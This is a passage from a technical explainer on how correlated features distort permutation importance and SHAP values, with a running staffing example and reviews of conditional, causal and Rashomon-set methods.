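Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test for this problem in random forests. The analyst adds a column of random numbers before training. The test then shuffles each feature and measures how far the shuffled cases lie from the training cases in the same leaves. A distance larger than the one from shuffling the random column suggests that the feature's score depends on extrapolation. In one simulation, eight features had equal effects, and six of them belonged to two correlated groups. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last, whereas a version that accounts for correlation ranked them first. The test flagged the six correlated features. It stops working with many features and few cases, because all the distances become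 similar in high dimensions. It had already begun to fail by 250 features, with samples of up to 150 cases.

### Does correlation inflate or deflate the score?

For several years, researchers reported contradictory findings about how correlation between features affects permutation importance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (*Conditional variable importance for random forests*, 2008) found that it overrates correlated features. They simulated 12 features. The first four had a correlation of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were uncorrelated and had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, so each correlated feature had an uncorrelated counterpart with an effect of the same size. The correlated features got far higher scores, especially when each split could choose from only a few features.

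Permutation importance can overrate a proxy for two reasons. First, a tree's first split considers each feature on its own, so a proxy can look as good as the feature it stands in for. Second, shuffling a feature breaks its link to the other features as well as its link to the outcome, and breaking either link can raise the error.

Nicodemus and Malley reported in 2009 that, over all the splits in a forest, trees split on uncorrelated features more often, and that the permutation score is unbiased when no feature affects the outcome. The two sides then collaborated on *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley, Strobl and colleagues, 2010), rerunning the 12-feature simulation on 500 data sets of 2,000 cases. The correlated features' scores were only about 0.014 higher when every coefficient was set to zero,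 but they were inflated again with the original coefficients.

The fourth feature shows why the two sides could disagree. Its coefficient is 0, but its correlation with the outcome is 0.79 because it correlates with three features that matter. The fifth has a coefficient of −5 and a correlation of only −0.36. A high score for the fourth feature is a mistake if the score should reflect coefficients, but reasonable if it should reflect how well a feature predicts on its own. Nicodemus and colleagues therefore conclude that whether to call this a bias depends on the application. In genetics, markers near a causal variant tend to correlate with it, so high scores for the whole cluster help locate it. In a policy ranking, the same behaviour would give high ranks to features that are only proxies for the ones that matter.

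Other studies found that correlation lowers the score. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) explains how this can happen. It assumes that the outcome is a sum of separate functions of the features, plus noise, and that the model has learned this rule exactly. A feature's score is then twice the variance of its own term, regardless of its correlation with the other features. For AI use in the model with X1 alone, this gives 2 × 1 = 2.

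The effect of correlation thus depends on what else stays fixed as it rises. Strobl and colleagues fixed the coefficients. The exact score does not change in that case, so the inflation must come from how forests choose splits and extrapolate. Suppose instead that each of two features keeps the same correlation τ with the outcome while the correlation c between them rises. They increasingly carry the same information, so each one's coefficient shrinks to τ/(1 + c) and each one's score to

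2·(τ/(1 + c))²

If two features each have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, each one's permutation importance falls from 0.98 when the features are uncorrelated to 0.27 when their correlation with each other is 0.9. Scores fall further in larger groups. If ten features have correlations of 0.5 with each other and 0.7 with the outcome, each scores only 0.03.

This can reverse a ranking. In an example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two features have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and four independent features have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives 0.27 for each of the pair and 0.72 for each of the four. If the analyst removes one of the pair and retrains, the other's score rises to 0.98, moving it from fifth place to first. In a policy study, a feature could therefore become the "top driver" just because an analyst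 removed a redundant column.

### Conditional permutation and drop-and-refit

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation as a remedy. It shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar in the other features, so a sector with heavy AI use gets the staff numbers of another sector with heavy AI use. The resulting score is called conditional importance. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for these methods, treats it as a case of relative feature importance, where the analyst chooses which other features to hold similar. Holding none of them similar gives ordinary permutation importance, and holding all of them similar gives conditional importance.

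In a random forest, the method of Strobl and colleagues uses each tree's cut points to divide the cases into a grid, then shuffles the feature's values within each cell. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes another method, which works for any model. It predicts the feature from the others and adds the prediction error from a different case. This assumes the errors are unrelated to the other features, which is true for jointly normal data but often false otherwise.

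In the staffing example, X1 equals 0.9·X2 plus a remainder r with variance 0.19. Conditional permutation keeps 0.9·X2 and replaces r with another sector's remainder, r′. The error of the model with X1 alone is then r − r′ + noise, with variance 0.19 + 0.19 + 1 = 1.38. AI use therefore scores 0.38, the increase over the original error variance of 1.

The other common alternative, drop-and-refit importance, is the column-deletion method that Parr and colleagues recommend. Without AI use, the best remaining model is 0.9·X2, with an error of 1.19, so AI use scores 0.19. This is half the conditional score because the retrained model only lacks the missing information, whereas the original model also adds error by using r′ as if it were real. Hooker and Mentch prove that this two-to-one ratio holds approximately for linear models in general.

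AI use, the only feature with a direct effect on incidents, scores 2 under ordinary permutation but 0.38 under conditional permutation and 0.19 under drop-and-refit. With scores this low, it could easily rank below a feature with a weaker effect. Suppose we add a feature X3 that is unrelated to the others and has half the effect of AI use, so that Y = X1 + 0.5·X3 + noise. Ordinary permutation ranks AI use first, by 2.00 to 0.50. Conditional permutation ranks X3 first, by 0.50 to 0.38, and so does drop-and-refit, by 0.25 to 0.19. As the correlation between AI use and staff approaches 1, the conditional permutation and drop-and-refit scores for AI use both fall towards zero.

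Altmann found the same reversal in random forests trained on 1,000 simulated cases with four equally important features. When two of the features were highly correlated, ordinary permutation gave those two an average rank of about 1.5 and the others about 3.5. Drop-and-refit tended to give the opposite order.

### Three scores for three questions

The three methods give different results because they measure different things. This table gives the scores under each model for AI use and AI staff, in that order.

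| Model | Ordinary permutation | Conditional permutation | Drop-and-refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 2.00, 0 | 0.38, 0 | 0.19, 0 |
| Half and half | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.19, 0 | 0.19, 0 |
| X2 alone | 0, 1.62 | 0, 0 | 0.19, 0 |

Drop-and-refit gives the same answer in every row because it retrains and ignores the model the analyst started with. (The table assumes that retraining finds the best model for the available features.)

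In the bottom row, staff numbers have a conditional score of 0 even though the model predicts from them alone. Among sectors with the same AI use, staff numbers have no relationship to incidents, so swapping them between those sectors does not make the predictions worse on average. The conditional score is therefore good at exposing proxies but poor at describing what a model uses. It can expose a proxy only if the data include the cause. Without AI use in the data, there would be nothing to hold similar, and staff numbers would score 1.62 again.

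An auditor who wants to know what a deployed model depends on should use ordinary permutation, with a check for extrapolation. A statistics office deciding whether to keep paying for its survey of AI use needs drop-and-refit, because that score, 0.19, is the accuracy it would lose without the survey. A researcher who asks whether staff numbers add any information about incidents beyond what AI use provides needs the conditional score. None of the three scores measures how many incidents a cut in AI use would prevent.

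Strobl and colleagues say that conditional permutation better reflects each feature's "true impact", by which they mean the coefficients in their simulation. In that simulation, the two correlated features with coefficients of 5 scored almost the same as the two uncorrelated features with coefficients of −5. But an exact conditional score for the true model would be about 6.6 for each correlated feature and 50 for each uncorrelated one. The scores probably matched the coefficients because the conditioning was incomplete, so some inflation remained in the correlated features' scores and offset the deflation. When Nicodemus and colleagues grew larger trees, which give a finer grid for conditioning, the uncorrelated features outscored the correlated ones, which fits this explanation. Conditional permutation was also so slow that they ran it on only 500 of the 2,000 cases.

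Strobl and colleagues also mention hospital research in which complication rates and death rates correlate until researchers account for how ill the patients were. A conditional score would rightly discount complications, because the data include severity of illness. But a real cause would also score zero if it acted only through another measured feature, as hiring would if its whole effect came from increasing AI use.

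An analyst can avoid dividing credit between correlated features by treating them as a group. Hooker and Mentch call removing or shuffling pairs of features together, then retraining, the most reliable check they know for shared credit. Even without retraining, shuffling AI use and AI staff as a block, so that each sector receives both values from the same other sector, gives importance scores of 2.00 for the model with X1 alone, 1.90 for the half-and-half model and 1.62 for the model with X2 alone. These are much closer to each other than the separate scores, and the shuffle creates no sector with heavy AI use and no staff. The analyst can then report that the scale of a sector's AI operations predicts incidents, but not which part of it does.

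### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers try to avoid extrapolation but disagree about what the correct score is. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, regard the conditional score as too low for correlated features. Their method changes the feature's value only slightly in each case. To score staff numbers, it divides them into narrow bands, moves each sector from the bottom of its band to the top, and records how the prediction changes. Adding up the average changes from band to band produces a curve, whose variance is the importance score. Another version keeps the individual changes separate to capture interactions between features as well.

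For a linear model, the score is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, however correlated the features are. In the staffing example, AI use scores 1 and AI staff scores 0 in the model with X1 alone. Both score 0.25 in the half-and-half model. In the model with X2 alone, AI use scores 0 and AI staff scores 0.81.

One test of the new method used neural networks trained on 200 cases with two highly correlated features of roughly equal importance. Across 100 repetitions, permutation importance and the new method were both about right on average, but the permutation scores varied two to four times as much relative to their size. In its worst repetition, permutation importance gave the two features scores of 0.20 and 0.93, while the new method gave 0.20 and 0.38 in its worst.

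One version of the method overstates importance when the model's predictions are jagged, as those of forests and boosted trees can be, so Zhu and Apley developed another that smooths out some of the noise. Both versions still describe only the model. The half-and-half model gives staff numbers and AI use the same weight, so the method scores them equally. Zhu and Apley also warn against causal readings, using the example of scurvy. Sailors who ate citrus avoided the disease, but boiled citrus juice did not protect against it, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that prevents it.

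Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffling in four steps. First, they replace each value with the value of the same rank in a standard normal distribution. Second, they predict the feature from the others on this new scale. Third, they shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions. Finally, they convert the results to the original scale, so no value falls outside the observed range. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are jointly normal after the first step, a condition known as a Gaussian copula.

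On Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature test, the method came close to the conditional scores, which are the correct values in this comparison, for linear models and neural networks, and was more variable for forests. The conditional score for x1 and x2 is 0.033, compared with 0.167 when they are independent. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two scores of their own based on accumulated local effects. One produced values and a ranking far from the conditional ones. The other, based on how steeply the predictions change, gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, as if they were uncorrelated. Equal importance is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard, because all five features have the same coefficient.

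The Gaussian condition is also a real restriction. In one simulation, Foote and Krizanc use the sine and cosine of a random angle as two features, so the data points lie on a circle. The features are uncorrelated, but each determines the other up to sign. The best prediction of one from the other is always zero, so shuffling the prediction errors is the same as shuffling the feature itself, which creates points far from the circle. The same problem would arise if, for example, the sectors with the most and the least AI both had few specialist staff and those in the middle had many.

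## What SHAP values divide up

Permutation importance scores a feature on a whole data set. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a single prediction among the features. If a model predicts 5 incidents for one sector and an average of 3 across all sectors, the SHAP values of that sector's features add up to 2. To rank features, analysts usually average each feature's SHAP values across all sectors, ignoring minus signs.

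SHAP divides credit among features using a rule from game theory. Applying the rule requires deciding what the model would predict if it did not know a feature's value. When features are correlated, two reasonable answers give very different scores.

### Shapley's rule

In 1953 the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley worked out how partners could share what they earn together. Suppose Ann would earn 4 alone, Bob would earn 2 alone, and together they earn 10. If Ann starts and Bob joins her, Ann adds 4 and Bob adds 6. If Bob starts, he adds 2 and Ann adds 8. Shapley's rule gives each partner the average of what they add across all possible orders, so Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 4.

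For n players, player j's share is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include j, v(S) is what that group earns, and |S| is its size. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. With two players the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

where ∅ is the empty group.

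Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total; a player who never adds anything gets nothing; two players who always add the same amount get the same share; and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. In SHAP, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only the features in S. The uniqueness proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, because it suggests that there is one correct way to divide up a prediction.

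### Predicting without a feature

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so an analyst who wants to leave one out usually fills the gap with many different values and averages the predictions. Marginal SHAP draws those values from the whole data set, while conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that match the known features.

In the staffing example, one model predicts incidents from AI use (X1) alone. For a sector with x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1, it predicts 1.5 more incidents than average. The table gives v(S), measured from the average, for each set S of known features.

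| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| AI use | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AI staff | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two versions differ only in the third row, where the analyst knows only the number of AI staff. The marginal version averages the model's output over sectors with every level of AI use, which gives 0. The conditional version averages it over sectors with that number of AI staff, whose AI use is 0.9 on average.

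Under the marginal version, AI staff get ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1.5 − 1.5) = 0, and AI use gets the whole 1.5. Under the conditional version, AI staff get ½ · (0.9 − 0) + ½ · (1.5 − 1.5) = 0.45, which leaves 1.05 for AI use. For any sector, conditional SHAP gives 0.45·x2 to AI staff and x1 − 0.45·x2 to AI use, even though the model doesn't use the staff column.

If both features are normally distributed, the three models from the staffing example have these mean absolute scores, with AI use first and AI staff second.

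| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 0.80, 0 | 0.50, 0.36 |
| Half and half | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.42, 0.42 |
| X2 alone | 0, 0.72 | 0.32, 0.45 |

So for the first model, a chart labelled "SHAP importance" could show AI staff at zero or at almost three quarters of the score for AI use, depending on whether it uses marginal or conditional scores. Marginal scores depend heavily on which model the analyst happened to train. Conditional scores vary less, because correlated features share the credit whichever one the formula contains. As the correlation approaches 1, the two features' conditional scores converge in all three models.

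### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form. Because that form is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal form, which gives the same answer when features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal form is the right definition. They distinguish the real properties of a case from the numbers entered into the program. The program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the world. To measure one input's effect, an analyst should set its value and let the other inputs vary as they normally do, which gives the average prediction used in the marginal form. Under this definition, a feature that the program ignores always scores zero.

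This is a causal argument only about the program, so it does not establish whether changing the real number of AI staff would change incidents. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most commonly used SHAP packages now compute the marginal version.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to the conditional version in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019). They point out that Shapley's properties apply to the game v, which an analyst builds from the model and the data, so they need not hold for the model itself. In one of their examples, the model is y² and does not use a second feature, x. For a rare case with x = 5 and y = 5, the prediction is about 22.5 above average, and conditional SHAP gives 11.25 to each feature. If x were a protected characteristic that the developers had excluded, an auditor could wrongly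 conclude that the model used it.

The conditional version also needs data on matching cases, which may not exist. If every value of a patient's ten measurements is unique in the data set, the only matching patient is that patient, and all ten features get equal shares. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes data set is enough to cause this. Counting similar patients as matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar they have to be. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace missing features with the values of one chosen reference case, but a different reference case gives different scores.

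Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both versions are useful and that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each version of SHAP, and set the top features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster under the marginal ranking, because the conditional one ranked some features highly that the model barely used. Marginal SHAP is therefore the better guide for an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan.

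Their other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. The model was a lasso regression, which sometimes kept a correlated gene and dropped the real cause. Conditional SHAP recovered the cause by sharing credit between correlated genes. Marginal SHAP did about as well when applied to a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. That regression took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took 6 hours.

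The conditional score is "true to the data" in that it shows which features carry information about the prediction. A proxy carries such information even if it isn't a cause. Sharing credit helped in the gene test because the model had missed some of the causes. In the staffing example, the first model already relies on the right feature, and sharing credit gives 0.36 to a feature that may have no effect at all.

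Like ordinary permutation importance, the marginal version has an extrapolation problem, because it combines one sector's staff numbers with another's AI use. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) rejects such artificial cases and argues that an explanation should describe a model on the kind of data it works with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is less strict and accepts dependence on the reference data, provided that researchers name the data they chose. "The Shapley value" of a feature is undefined unless the reference data are specified.

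*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in a fraud-detection study with 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but explanations consistently made reviewers more confident.

### What the average absolute value hides

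A mean absolute SHAP value has no sign. If the model in the staffing example predicted −X1 instead of X1, AI use would still score 0.80. A ranking can therefore put a feature that lowers the predicted number of incidents next to one that raises it, without showing which is which.

Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value also hides interactions. Suppose two independent features, x1 and x2, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. One model predicts 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, and the other predicts x1·x2. Both features have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5 in both models. In the first model, raising x1 from −1 to +1 always adds 1 to the prediction. In the second, it adds 2 if x2 is +1 and subtracts 2 if x2 is −1, so the average change is zero. A minister who saw only the rankings would expect raising x1 to have the same effect in both models.

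The usual reply is to plot the individual values. In the first model, every case with x1 = +1 has a SHAP value of +0.5 for that feature, and in the second, half of those cases have −0.5. The plot shows that another feature affects x1's SHAP value in the second model, but not which one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) recommends looking at many values in this way, but warns that such plots can still mislead when the model is not additive, meaning not a sum of separate functions of the features.

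SHAP explains a model's predictions, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose an overfitted model predicts X1 + 0.5·R, where R is a column of random numbers with variance 1. Including R raises the error from 1.00 to 1.25. Marginal SHAP gives R a score of 0.40, half that of AI use, because R changes the predictions. Permutation importance on new data gives R a score of zero.

This is a defect only if the reader wants to know about accuracy. An auditor of a deployed system would want to know that random numbers were moving its output. Shapley's rule can also divide up accuracy, if v(S) is the variance that the best model using only the features in S can explain. In the staffing example, v is 1.00 for AI use alone, 0.81 for AI staff alone and 1.00 for both, so AI use gets 0.595 and AI staff get 0.405. Random numbers get no credit under this method, but proxies still do.

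Rankings can also change when the analyst retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the top feature changed in 68% of 77 public data sets.

### Can SHAP predict what a model will do?

A SHAP value depends on the comparison group as well as on the model and the person. A positive value therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and a value near zero doesn't mean that the feature makes no difference, though people often read SHAP values this way. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts x1 − x2² and a person with x2 = 4. Raising x2 slightly lowers this person's prediction at a rate of 8 per unit, whatever the comparison group. If x2 ranges evenly from 2 to 5 in that group, the average of x2² is 13 and the SHAP value of x2 is 13 − 16 = −3. If it ranges evenly from 2 to 8, the average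 is 28 and the SHAP value is 28 − 16 = +12.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this weakness affects every method that, like SHAP, satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

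Suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of a model near one case, such as whether the prediction rises or falls with income, using only the SHAP value. A useful rule for deciding would be right more often than chance whichever behaviour the model has. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee this if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks.

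The proof changes the model's predictions only for cases far from the one being explained. With one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction for that case minus the average prediction. If the prediction increases with the feature near the case, raising the predictions for distant cases raises the average and can lower the SHAP value to any number, while the model near the case stays the same. A model whose prediction decreases with the feature near the case can be adjusted to have the same SHAP value, so the value cannot show which way the prediction moves there.

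SHAP can also mislead outside this worst case. For a very simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the SHAP value gives the wrong direction in between 25% and 50% of models. They also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets, varied features by up to 10% of their range, and tested whether SHAP could identify which way the prediction moved, or whether it moved much at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case could do better on tabular data, but none of the methods did on images.

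Their recommendation is to query the model directly, by changing the feature and recording the predictions. That is cheap and answers the question exactly.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where the marginal SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, so a plot of the values recovers the coefficient. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* adds that SHAP values are informative if they are locally stable, meaning that they stay within a known tolerance over a region of similar cases. Analysts rarely have a guarantee of this, since the values can only be stable if the model is. In one of the paper's examples, people of almost the same age had both positive and negative SHAP values for age.

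*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if there is one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. This agrees with the advice to shuffle AI use and AI staff as a block.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Researchers who use formal logic to explain predictions raise a different objection. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. If no such set includes the feature, it is irrelevant, and changing it alone cannot change the prediction.

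*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. The model predicts 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and otherwise predicts 0. When all four features are 0, the prediction is 0. Fixing the last three features at 0 guarantees that prediction, so the first is irrelevant.

Yet the first feature has the largest SHAP value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the average prediction is 3/16. Learning that the first feature is 0 raises the average to 3/8, because the model predicts 1 only when that feature is 0. Under the rule, the first feature gets credit for this rise, although it makes no difference to the prediction once the other three values are known.

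Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in at least one of the 16 cases. But this happened in at most 10% of all cases, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score in only about 0.2%.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of yes-or-no features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the examples to features with more than two values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) applies the criticism to SHAP with a reference case.

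Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. SHAP describes how a case came to differ from the average case, and the first feature did push the average prediction up. They answer that a person trying to change the outcome would start with the top-ranked feature and find that changing it does nothing. They prove that a smallest set of changes that flips a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature.

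Both sides are right about their own question, and they disagree over which question users have in mind. A loan applicant wants to know what to change, and the logical definition is better for that. The counterexamples do not show that SHAP fails to measure how far features move predictions from the average.

### Colliders and suppression

Even a perfectly accurate model and an exact calculation can give a feature a misleading score. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Their formula for the reading is

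G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes has a probability of 15%, and C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. Breakfast has nothing to do with having diabetes.

Suppose the reading is 125. From that number alone, the probability of diabetes is about 7%. If the doctor learns that the patient ate only 20 grams, the expected reading without diabetes is 93, so breakfast cannot explain the high result and the probability rises to 96%. If the patient ate 100 grams, the expected reading without diabetes is 125, and the probability falls almost to zero.

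The Shapley value for breakfast, computed from the best possible predictions, is therefore ½ · 0 + ½ · (0.96 − 0.07) = 0.44 after the small breakfast and about −0.04 after the large one. In a plot of these values for many patients, big breakfasts seem to protect against diabetes.

The glucose reading is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. The causes are unrelated in the population, but among patients with the same reading, less of one implies more of the other. Breakfast is a suppressor, like the drift reading in the thermometer example.

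Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context", to remove this effect. The ordinary calculation compares predictions with and without a feature after observing the other features. Theirs asks instead what would happen if someone set the others by hand, so the change from adding feature X to a set S becomes

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where E is the average. A glucose reading that somebody has set by hand contains no information about diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast cannot explain it away and scores zero. The glucose reading keeps its ordinary value, 0.36 for the patient with the small breakfast. One cost is that the values no longer add up. This patient's probability is 0.81 above the average, and the method gives out only 0.36 of it.

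A second simulated example used body mass index (BMI), a blood glucose reading and average blood sugar. High BMI raised the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values suggested the opposite because both blood measurements are colliders between BMI and diabetes. The cc-Shapley values had the correct sign. On real data for eight proteins, the ordinary values gave one protein a mixed or negative relationship with the target, although the relationship was slightly positive when that protein was considered by itself. The cc-Shapley values also gave it a slightly positive relationship.

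The method requires a causal graph, assumes that no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones, and fits two models for every combination of feature and context. It also doesn't measure the effect of changing a feature. The glucose reading scores highly, for example, but altering the reading wouldn't cure diabetes.

### Adding a causal graph

Other variants build causal knowledge into different parts of Shapley's rule. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the requirement that interchangeable features get equal credit. It uses only the orderings in which causes come before their effects, so a cause gets credit for the effect it has through later features. An analyst who knows only part of the causal order can still use this method.

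Do-Shapley values change v(S) to E[Y | do(S)], the average outcome if someone set the features in S and let the rest respond. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with an example in which age affects education, both affect seniority, and all three affect salary. Marginal SHAP ignores that a degree can lead to a senior post. Conditional SHAP accounts for this, but also lets a degree change a person's age, because older and younger people differ in education. Do-Shapley gives the person a degree, lets seniority respond and leaves age alone.

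The staffing example shows how much the score for AI staff depends on the causal graph. The table gives that score under each of the three causal explanations that fit the example's data equally well. The scores are for a sector with staff level x2 and come from the model with X1 alone, which also gives the best possible prediction.

| Method | Staff follow AI use | Staff lead to AI use | Budget causes both |
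|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.45·x2 | 0.45·x2 | 0.45·x2 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | 0.9·x2 | 0.45·x2 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.45·x2 | 0.45·x2 | 0.45·x2 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0.45·x2 | 0 |
| Effect of setting staff to x2 | 0 | 0.9·x2 | 0 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP values are the same in every column because they use only the model and the data. The do-Shapley score is zero when hiring has no effect. When hiring has an effect, the score is half of it, because Shapley's rule splits the credit between staff and the AI use through which staff affect the outcome. A government considering a hiring freeze needs the last row, which anyone who knows enough to compute do-Shapley values can compute directly.

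Parafita and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the causal graph, and that the graph and the data together determine the effect of setting every combination of features. They make the calculation more practical by training one causal model to estimate all of these effects, instead of using a separate formula for each.

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the graph from the data. Their algorithm tests which variables remain related once others are held fixed, then works out the directions of the arrows where it can. In the staffing data, it could find that AI staff have no direct link to incidents, because the two are unrelated among sectors with the same AI use. It could not determine whether hiring leads to AI use or the reverse, and it would miss a budget that nobody had recorded.

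In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) estimate the last row of the table without using Shapley's rule. They define a feature's importance as the change in the average outcome when the feature is set to one standard deviation above its mean instead of one below. They simulated datasets from known causal systems, so that they could calculate the true effects, and trained a neural network to predict those effects from the data alone.

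On new simulated systems, the correlation between the estimates and the true effects ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, depending on the type of system, and was lowest when there were hidden confounders. SHAP gave high scores to features that were consequences of the outcome, and a low score to a real cause that acted entirely through another feature, as hiring does in the middle column of the table.

The network's causal assumptions come from its training simulations. When several causal systems fit a table equally well, the network returns an average of their effects, weighted by how common each system was in training. Linear systems with normally distributed noise are the standard example, and the staffing example is one of them if its noise is normal. In that case, even with unlimited data, the network's estimate for AI staff would be a weighted average of zero and the effect in the middle column,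 with weights that depend on the simulations its developers chose.

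## How uncertain a ranking is

Most of the staffing scores so far are what an analyst would get with unlimited data and a known formula. A real analyst has a few hundred cases and an algorithm that uses random numbers, so the published ranking is one of several the same study could have produced.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What could have been different | Does an interval from one trained model cover it? |
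|---|---|---|
| Test cases | The cases on which the analyst computes the score | Yes |
| Approximation | The random shuffles, or the feature combinations that SHAP software samples | Yes, if the analyst repeats the calculation |
| Training cases | The cases the algorithm learned from | No |
| Random seed | The random choices the algorithm makes during training | No |
| Choice of model | The algorithm and its settings, or which of several near-equal models to report | No |

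A feature ranking can change with the choice of test cases, even when the model stays the same. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) trained one XGBoost model on bike rentals and ranked its features by SHAP on samples of 50 test cases. Across 1,000 samples, one ranking came up 69% of the time and another 29%, with month and working day in different positions.

Retraining usually matters more. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, calls a pair of features unstable if its order flips more than 10% of the time. On a breast cancer data set with 30 features (435 pairs), the researchers trained 50 XGBoost models with different seeds on the same data and scored them all on the same test cases. They found that 102 pairs were unstable. When the training and test cases also varied, the number rose to 162.

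They used neural networks to separate the instability caused by approximation from that caused by retraining. When they recomputed the SHAP values of one fixed network 20 times, with a different sample of 50 reference cases each time, 11% of the pairs were unstable. With 200 reference cases, this fell to 4%. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable. An interval that accounts only for the approximation would therefore have missed most of the variation.

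Fixing the seed hides the uncertainty in a ranking but doesn't remove it. XGBoost produces the same model for every seed if every tree uses all the rows and columns, but models trained that way on different 80% subsets of the data still ranked 45 pairs of features in different orders.

### The range across near-equal models

Instead of asking how much a ranking varies by accident, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici ask in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* how much it could vary among all the models that predict well. They start from a class of models, such as all linear formulas, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The near-equal models, which they call a Rashomon set, are

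R(ε) = all models f in the class with error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε

The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. For each feature, model class reliance is the lowest and the highest permutation importance that any model in the set gives it:

[ min importance(f), max importance(f) ], over all f in R(ε)

A high minimum means that no model in the class can predict well without relying on the feature. A low maximum means that no good model relies on it much.

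The ranges for the staffing example follow from the formula for linear models. They cover all linear formulas in AI use (X1) and AI staff (X2) whose error is within 0.05 of the error of the best one, X1 alone. As in the earlier tables, the scores are differences in error. The score for AI use ranges from 0.55 to 4.35, and the score for AI staff from −0.02 to 0.45. The lowest score for AI use comes from the half-and-half model and the highest from 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2, both of which have an error of 1.05.

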